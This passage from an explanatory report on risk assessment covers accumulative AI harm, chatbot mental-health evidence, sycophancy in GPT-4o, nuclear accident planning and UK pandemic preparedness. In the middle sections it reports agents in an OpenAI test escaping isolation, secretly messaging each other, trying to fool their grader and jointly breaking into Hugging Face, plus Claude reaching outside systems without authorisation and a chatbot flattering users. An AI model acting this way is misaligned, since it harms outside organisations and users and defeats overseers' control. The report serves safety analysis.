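*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) rebuts the reply that calling a conclusion absurd doesn't refute it, and that it is hard to say what is wrong with one more turn of the switch if that turn is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off. The paper uses a version with one victim and a machine that has levels from 0 (no discomfort) to 1,000 (horrible discomfort).

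Imagine two lotteries, each with a thousand equally likely numbers. In the first, the numbers set the victim's machine to levels 0 to 999, in order. In the second, they set it to levels 1 to 1,000. Whichever number comes up, the second lottery sets the machine one level higher. If a single level never makes the victim worse off, switching the victim from the first lottery to the second is guaranteed to do no harm and so, by the same reasoning as before, is permissible. But the lotteries offer identical chances of every level from 1 to 999. The switch only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse for the victim. So it cannot be true both that no single step makes things worse and that acts of this kind are always permissible.

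Elga's argument does not address people who accept that a single act might make a difference but think the chance is too small to matter. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, answer that a small chance of triggering a large harm is as bad as the certainty of a small one. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a philosophy blog post, argues that the expected result is much the same whether many contributions each make a tiny difference or a few of them trigger large changes. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the consequentialists' answer, and philosophers have not settled the question.

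Most organisations that deploy an agent can avoid the dispute because, like the torturers in the first case who each turn the switch a thousand times, they are responsible for all of the small acts. The retailer is responsible for all 200,000 refunds, so it cannot excuse the total by pointing out how little each one contributed. The case is harder when thousands of separate companies each run an assistant that makes the public slightly worse informed, or slightly easier to defraud, and no company's share is noticeable. Parfit's question about sets of acts then applies, and no company will come to it by applying its own tier scheme.

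### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to existential catastrophes, which are events that cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers on AI have usually pictured such a catastrophe as sudden. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, has the goal of making paperclips and eliminates humanity to avoid being switched off or to obtain materials. Kasirzadeh calls this sudden route the decisive pathway and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

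| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system with the wrong goals | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| How it spreads | Quickly, into almost every system society depends on | Through particular groups of connected systems, whose problems then interact |
| How it ends | Each gain in power makes the next easier, with nothing to halt the process | The ability to recover declines until a further shock causes collapse |

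Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into power and communication networks, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have recovered from the same attack if the earlier harms had not weakened it.

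Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but it only partly answers the objection, because the world recovered and the hypothesis is about collapse without recovery. The scenario also relies on a very large trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. Any scheme would put such an attack in its top tier, so the scenario does not show that small harms would be enough by themselves.

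A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, and acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to quantify accumulative risk. For now, the hypothesis describes how catastrophe could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is.

Kasirzadeh identifies a gap in how organisations choose what to assess. A developer that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its most powerful model mainly guards against the decisive pathway. The accumulative pathway doesn't require any single system to be especially capable. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

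### Trajectory neglect

Harm can also accumulate within one person's use of a chatbot. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper that builds on Kasirzadeh's work, argues that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper calls this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis.

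One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. But over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same interpretation, learn which explanations the user accepts, and make it harder for the user to consider alternatives.

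This differs from the refund agent, whose errors cost the same in any order. Li and colleagues stress that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Repeating a claim can make it seem more credible, a request for personal information can be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and details the user gave for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. A later reply can also undo the effect of an earlier one. Multiplying an error rate by the number of conversations would miss these effects.

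They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, there may be no striking event. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since a user who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, studying users over months is less clearly defined than testing single outputs, because researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. These difficulties are not evidence for or against the existence of the harm.

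Li and colleagues say that repetition and personalisation alone do not establish harm, because repeated use can also help people learn, support them or make them less lonely. In their view, anyone who alleges harm has to name a specific bad outcome and examine whether use of the AI contributed to it. Research on social media gives a reason for caution, since one study they cite found that the link between use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. Li and colleagues present no new data, and they offer the comparison with social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate. The next section covers evidence from experiments and records of deployed chatbots.

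The thesis is most convincing as a claim about what developers can infer from testing individual replies. A developer that samples thousands of replies and finds nothing unacceptable still can't conclude that months of use are safe, just as the retailer could not conclude from a $50 limit that a day of refunds was safe.

The main objection is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should be in proportion to the role a product plays, so a tool for one isolated task needs less study than a personal adviser that remembers its users. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns can require sensitive conversation histories, and that a safety system creates a new risk if it collects more personal information than it needs. The refund agent deals with most customers once, so the retailer could learn most of what it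 needs to know by counting errors and checking whether they cluster. Studying an assistant that advises the same person every day would require finding out how that person is doing.

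## Accumulated harm in deployed chatbots and groups of agents

A retailer can find its agent's bad refunds in its own accounts. A company that runs a chatbot can read what users type but learns much less about what happens to them afterwards. The best evidence so far on accumulated harm from chatbots comes from the counts of worrying conversations that AI companies have begun to publish and from a few studies that followed users for weeks or months. For groups of agents, the best evidence is a single well-documented incident from July 2026.

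### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% estimate is for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

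Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these small shares into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two categories. Some people belong to more than one category, so the figures cannot be added. A tester who examined 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of finding nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

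The estimates could be far off. OpenAI explains that a system for detecting rare conversations has to tolerate some false positives, or it will miss too many real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. The system must also miss some affected users, which would push the true number up.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any population this large are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. Estimating ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how many of these people would have been as ill without it, and OpenAI gives no such comparison. Users may also get help in a conversation about suicide.

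OpenAI says that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT reduced replies that fell short of the company's mental health guidelines by about 65% in ordinary use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI picked those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so neither the 27% nor the 92% describes ordinary use. OpenAI does not give the rate of bad replies in ordinary use before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many people received one.

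Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that made psychotic symptoms worse. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to bring on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, although 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

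The similarity between Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% and OpenAI's figures means little, although the researchers say the figures converge. The 0.013% is the share of patients for whom a clinician recorded a problem at some point in more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in one week. The hospital's count is also likely to be too low, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots.

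Volunteered accounts show a different pattern. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports of harm, of which 44.9% involved a suspected new mental illness and only 32.4% mentioned an earlier one. A survey of people who believe a chatbot harmed them cannot show how common such harm is, and people may be more likely to come forward if they were well before. Research on causes has barely begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on chatbots and psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented users.

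### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Most people who come to rely too much on a chatbot will never appear in a psychiatric record. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less extreme harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

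The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. A conversation counted as a severe distortion of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. It counted as a severe distortion of action if the user was handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

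Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. That figure is an extrapolation to a hypothetical chatbot, and another company's users and model could produce a very different rate.

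The average also hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Assessing a larger unit can therefore hide harm as well as reveal it, because a company that rated all conversations together would be averaging relationship advice with coding requests.

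In one group of severe cases, users suspected that other people were watching or persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, and the users' theories became more elaborate. Most groups of conversations with moderate or severe distortion of reality escalated in this way. Not all of this is compounding harm in the strict sense, since a reviewer would probably have objected to many of the replies even in isolation, but a reviewer reading only one reply could not have seen the escalation.

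Clinicians report slower changes too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who sleep badly or withdraw from people although no message was overtly unsafe. Sharma and colleagues argue that disempowerment compounds, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs will end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs. This is plausible, but they could not test this or check for the slower changes clinicians describe, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

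The researchers did look for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went badly. There are also reasons to suspect that the rates are too high. Someone who acts on a delusion may have held it before opening Claude, and although the model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, one step is the difference between moderate and severe.

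In feedback that users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues cannot say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people began sending feedback. If people tend to approve of replies that may harm them, training a model on their approval could produce more such replies.

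### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one flaw reached many people in a few days.

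The update combined several changes, including improvements to memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

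OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts, but it did not measure the right thing. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

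OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions, mentions lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to write about them, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed to these cases.

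### Following users over weeks and months

Researchers can separate a chatbot's effect from its users' existing problems by randomly assigning users to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this for three weeks with 1,364 people in the United States. Every other day, three groups discussed a personal matter with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

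At the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well other people seemed to understand them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

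A small average effect could still matter across millions of users. If satisfaction followed a bell curve and the whole curve moved down by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 3.6%, or 13,000 more people in every million. The trial does not show that this happens, because the people who are already worst off may react differently from everyone else. It also lasted only three weeks, and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many commercial products.

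Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer but did not assign them at random. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so, and those who did had lower well-being at the second survey. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between sustained heavy use and lower well-being.

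The effects were tiny. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense than average was predicted to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route, and initial use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because their social lives had deteriorated. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

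Some trials have found no harm, and others a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. If the groups were equal in size, the trial would detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but would probably miss one as small as the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people given a purpose-built well-being app than among those without it. *CoMPASS* (2026), which reviews research on companion chatbots, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

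The benefits and harms may both be real, since a product designed to improve well-being differs from one that agrees with everything a user says. There is still little evidence on the effects of chatbot use itself. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that an earlier randomised trial compared ways of using a chatbot but had no group that went without one.

None of these trials could have detected the rare, severe outcomes in OpenAI's figures. Suppose heavy chatbot use doubled the risk of a psychotic episode over a given period, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Only the companies have that many users. They already randomly assign users to different versions of a model to compare them, but OpenAI says its comparisons measure ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of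 which would show whether anyone became ill.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People mostly use a chatbot separately from one another, so the number harmed is roughly the number of users times each user's chance of harm. Agents that can communicate may do things together that none of them could do alone.

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Some escaped this isolation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the records at its offices for six days.

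METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that one or two agents had previously been thought to be involved in the attack.

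Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. The agents could not succeed honestly, so they looked for a way to fool the software that graded them. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. Hiding the solutions would not have removed the second motive.

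The agents divided up the work. One assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would gather information for the group. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. An assessor who treated the agents as independent, each with a small chance of misbehaving, would not have expected this much coordination or participation.

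OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. On 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an unrelated alert.

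The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, remained available to the public.

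METR notes that many agents' runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons, and that Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's own controls did not end the attack. The extent of the harm therefore depended partly on how quickly another company defended itself, and nobody assessing the test at OpenAI could have checked that beforehand.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives.

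### A unit that would have raised the tier

OpenAI could have assessed the test at several sizes.

| Unit | What an assessor would have considered | Likely effect on the tier |
|---|---|---|
| One task | An agent attacks practice software without internet access | None |
| One agent | A capable agent without its usual safeguards tries to escape | Strict isolation, which OpenAI already had |
| One test run | Tens of thousands of agents each have a chance to escape | Higher |
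| Everything using the same internal services, over several months | Agents can exchange messages and reuse what earlier agents left behind | Higher, with attention to the shared services |

The number of agents alone would have justified a stricter tier for the whole run. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one did would be about 86%. But this calculation leaves out the risk that agents cooperate. To assess that risk, the assessor would have had to check whether supposedly separate agents could reach each other through shared services.

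The period an assessment covers also matters. OpenAI found that models in training had started leaving messages for each other in May, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. On 19 July, agents from a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. An assessment of a single run, however large, would have missed what passed from one run to the next.

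OpenAI arguably already regarded the test as dangerous and isolated the agents for that reason, but the isolation failed. Although a higher tier does not fix an unknown weakness in software, it could have changed what happened after the first warning. A rule to stop the run at any sign of contact between agents would have ended the June run on the day of the alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but a system tested against a known incident tends to look better than it would have at the time.

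### Harm that no advance estimate would reveal

Assessing many conversations or agents together catches harm that the assessor missed only by not multiplying a known rate by the number of cases. Once Anthropic had measured one severe conversation in 1,300, anyone could calculate that, at that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 severe ones. Likewise, OpenAI knew how many agents it was launching and which services they shared.

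But the rates came from real use. Before ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI had no population in which to look for a problem that affects seven people in 10,000. It could have guessed that some users would be psychotic, but not how they would use the chatbot or how it would respond over months. Slow effects are even harder to detect before release. Zhang and colleagues needed a year to follow up their participants, and a company that waited a year for such results before each release would probably have already replaced the model it was studying.

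The GPT-4o update differs from these cases because a sycophancy test on the finished model before release might well have exposed the problem. OpenAI added such tests afterwards, and it now says that expert testers' doubts can block a release even when the test results look good.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find either one agent that started it or a test designed for several agents working together.

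By July, though, there was already evidence that agents might do something like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. That was early enough to revise an estimate that had been reasonable when the tests began.

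## What the word "realistic" leaves out

Assessing a larger unit reveals more harm, but the assessor still has to decide which of its failures are worth planning for. An assessor at OpenAI who considered the whole July test run would still have had to think of a break-in at another company and judge it likely enough to list. Policies usually limit the worst outcome to one that is "realistic", "plausible", "credible" or "reasonably foreseeable", and they seldom define the term.

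### Four words for the cut-off

Writers often treat the four words as synonyms, but each sends the assessor to look for different evidence.

| Word | What the assessor asks | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Does this fit how such systems, users and attackers behave? | Past incidents and ordinary use |
| Plausible | Can I describe a believable chain of causes? | An account of how it would happen |
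| Credible | Do experts take it seriously? | Expert judgment, sometimes a probability |
| Reasonably foreseeable | Should a careful person in my position have expected it? | What was known or knowable at the time |

Suppose a fraud ring finds wording that makes the refund agent approve any claim, and no retailer has ever reported such an attack. An assessor who asks what is realistic may leave it out, but would have to call it plausible, since attackers already take over agents with instructions hidden in emails. Whether it is credible depends on the expert, because an engineer who has spent a week trying to trick the agent may disagree with the company that sold it. It is very probably foreseeable, because security specialists have warned about such attacks, and a retailer can't excuse itself by not having read the warnings.

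Foreseeability is in one respect the most demanding of the four, because it covers what the assessor should have thought of as well as what they did. But people usually apply it after an accident, which by then looks more predictable than it did before.

None of the words comes with a number, although the decision often rests on one. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, left the most severe class of reactor accident out of its environmental impact statements. It put the probability at about one in 100 million and called such an accident not credible. The historian Thomas Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support this with more than judgment.

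### How scenarios drop off the list

The simplest reason to leave a scenario out is that it has never happened. But that is almost no evidence about a new system, though it is good evidence about one that has run unchanged for years. A week-old refund agent has no record of serious failures, even if it will have one next month. The assessor also has to decide how similar a past case must be to count as a precedent. Perhaps no AI agent has ever paid a million false refunds, but ordinary software, such as Knight Capital's, has repeated a wrong action until someone stopped it.

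An assessor may also leave a scenario out because a safeguard is supposed to prevent it. The retailer does not plan for a $5,000 refund, because its payment software rejects anything above $50. This is sensible if someone has tested the limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An assessor who trusted the isolation would have had no reason to list harm to outside organisations.

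A similar assumption affected the search for incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had not covered, although Claude had internet access in those too. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

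Scenarios that need several faults at once can be more likely than they look, because the faults may share a cause and there are many possible combinations. Two independent faults that each occur on one day in 1,000 will coincide about once in a million days, but a shared cause would make them coincide more often. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs. Suppose each pair has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. An assessor could fairly dismiss any single pair, but if the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes an accident is about 5% a year.

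Some scenarios are missing because nobody imagined them. An assessor who rejects a scenario for one of the other reasons has considered it and could write down why. Nobody can record why an unimagined scenario was left out, and the list looks just as complete without it.

### The maximum credible accident

The AEC used a filter like this for about two decades. It expected designers to show that a plant could survive a "maximum credible accident", later called a design basis accident. For a typical US power reactor, this was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so without water its fuel can melt. Designers therefore added emergency pumps to replace the lost water and a containment building to hold in whatever escaped.

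Anything worse than the maximum credible accident required those safeguards to fail as well. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, combined with failures of emergency cooling and containment, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the figure or ever would.

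By 1966 reactors had grown so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, which until then had been the last line of defence. Some advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted stronger containment. An AEC task force instead endorsed the industry's preference for making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC then redirected its safety research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. An industry association argued that nobody needed to study extreme accidents, since "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Ruling out an accident in this way can make the mistake harder to correct if the accident is in fact credible, because researchers who stop studying it are less likely to find the evidence.

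US reactor manufacturers showed the same confidence in a dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam generators. All four said this was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000, the lowest of which was about 40 billion times General Electric's figure.

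Independence can easily produce a gap of that size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown fails only if five relays all fail, and that each relay fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the relays are independent, the shutdown fails once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. Now suppose that a manufacturing defect disables all five together once in 10,000 attempts:

$$(10^{-3})^5 + 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-4}$$

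The shared defect accounts for nearly all of the risk, and adding a sixth relay of the same make would not reduce it. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, had allowed for such causes when he estimated that shutdowns fail about once in 1,000 attempts. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

Experience could not settle the dispute. The AEC's staff wanted any single accident scenario to have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. If that is a yearly rate, then by the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of refund audits, regulators would need 30 million reactor-years without a failure to be 95% confident that the limit was met, which would take a fleet of 1,000 reactors 30,000 years.

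### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from many possible accidents instead of designing around one. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the AEC's regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team's 1975 report identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Planning around the maximum credible accident had focused attention on the largest pipe, even though much of the danger came from smaller faults.

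The report's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and the NRC disowned the summary in early 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a small coolant leak that its operators made much worse.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed what happened on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A control room light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

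Emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the cooling system fill completely, and the water level in one of its tanks was rising. They concluded that there was too much water, so they turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In fact, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and at one point as much as two-thirds of the core was above water.

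Two closed valves also kept emergency water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The commission found that this distracted the operators but did not significantly affect the outcome. In the commission's view, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed the leak and shut the backup valve behind it, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. The operators later said they had never encountered that combination of events, either in running the plant or in simulator training.

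Several exclusions applied to this accident, which required more than one fault and required people to defeat a working safeguard. The President's Commission also found an example of an assumed safeguard in the licensing rules. Regulators concentrated on components labelled "safety-related", and other components did not have to meet the same design criteria. The relief valve was not given the label because the backup valve behind it could close a leak, and the backup valve was not given it because the relief valve was in front. Each decision was defensible alone, but together they left both valves out of the review.

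There was a precedent in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and the operators found the leak within about 20 minutes, so it suffered no serious damage.

Planning for the maximum credible accident still produced equipment that was useful in other accidents. Engineers had installed the emergency pumps for a large pipe break, and the same pumps could have handled the stuck valve if the operators had let them run. The containment building also remained standing. But the planning had not prepared people to recognise a smaller leak.

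### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies using a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Its National Risk Register defines this as the worst plausible form of a risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for new infectious diseases. It warned that influenza could make up to half the population ill and kill as many as 750,000 people. For a new infectious disease, it described several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

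Covid-19 was a new infectious disease that spread on the scale of pandemic influenza. By the end of 2023 it had killed more than 230,000 people in the UK, over 2,000 times the figure in the entry that nominally covered it. The influenza scenario was more severe than Covid-19 turned out to be, so planning for influenza should have been enough if severity were all that mattered.

In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Inquiry thought officials had good reason to put influenza first, but found that they had in effect excluded other diseases. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people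 and gave much less thought to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

The Inquiry also criticised planners for paying too little attention to how risks interact, to long-term risks and to the effects on vulnerable people. It considered a large coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad, and the government had held an exercise about MERS in 2016. Planners had assumed that an outbreak of a new disease of this kind would remain small, and they did not reconsider this.

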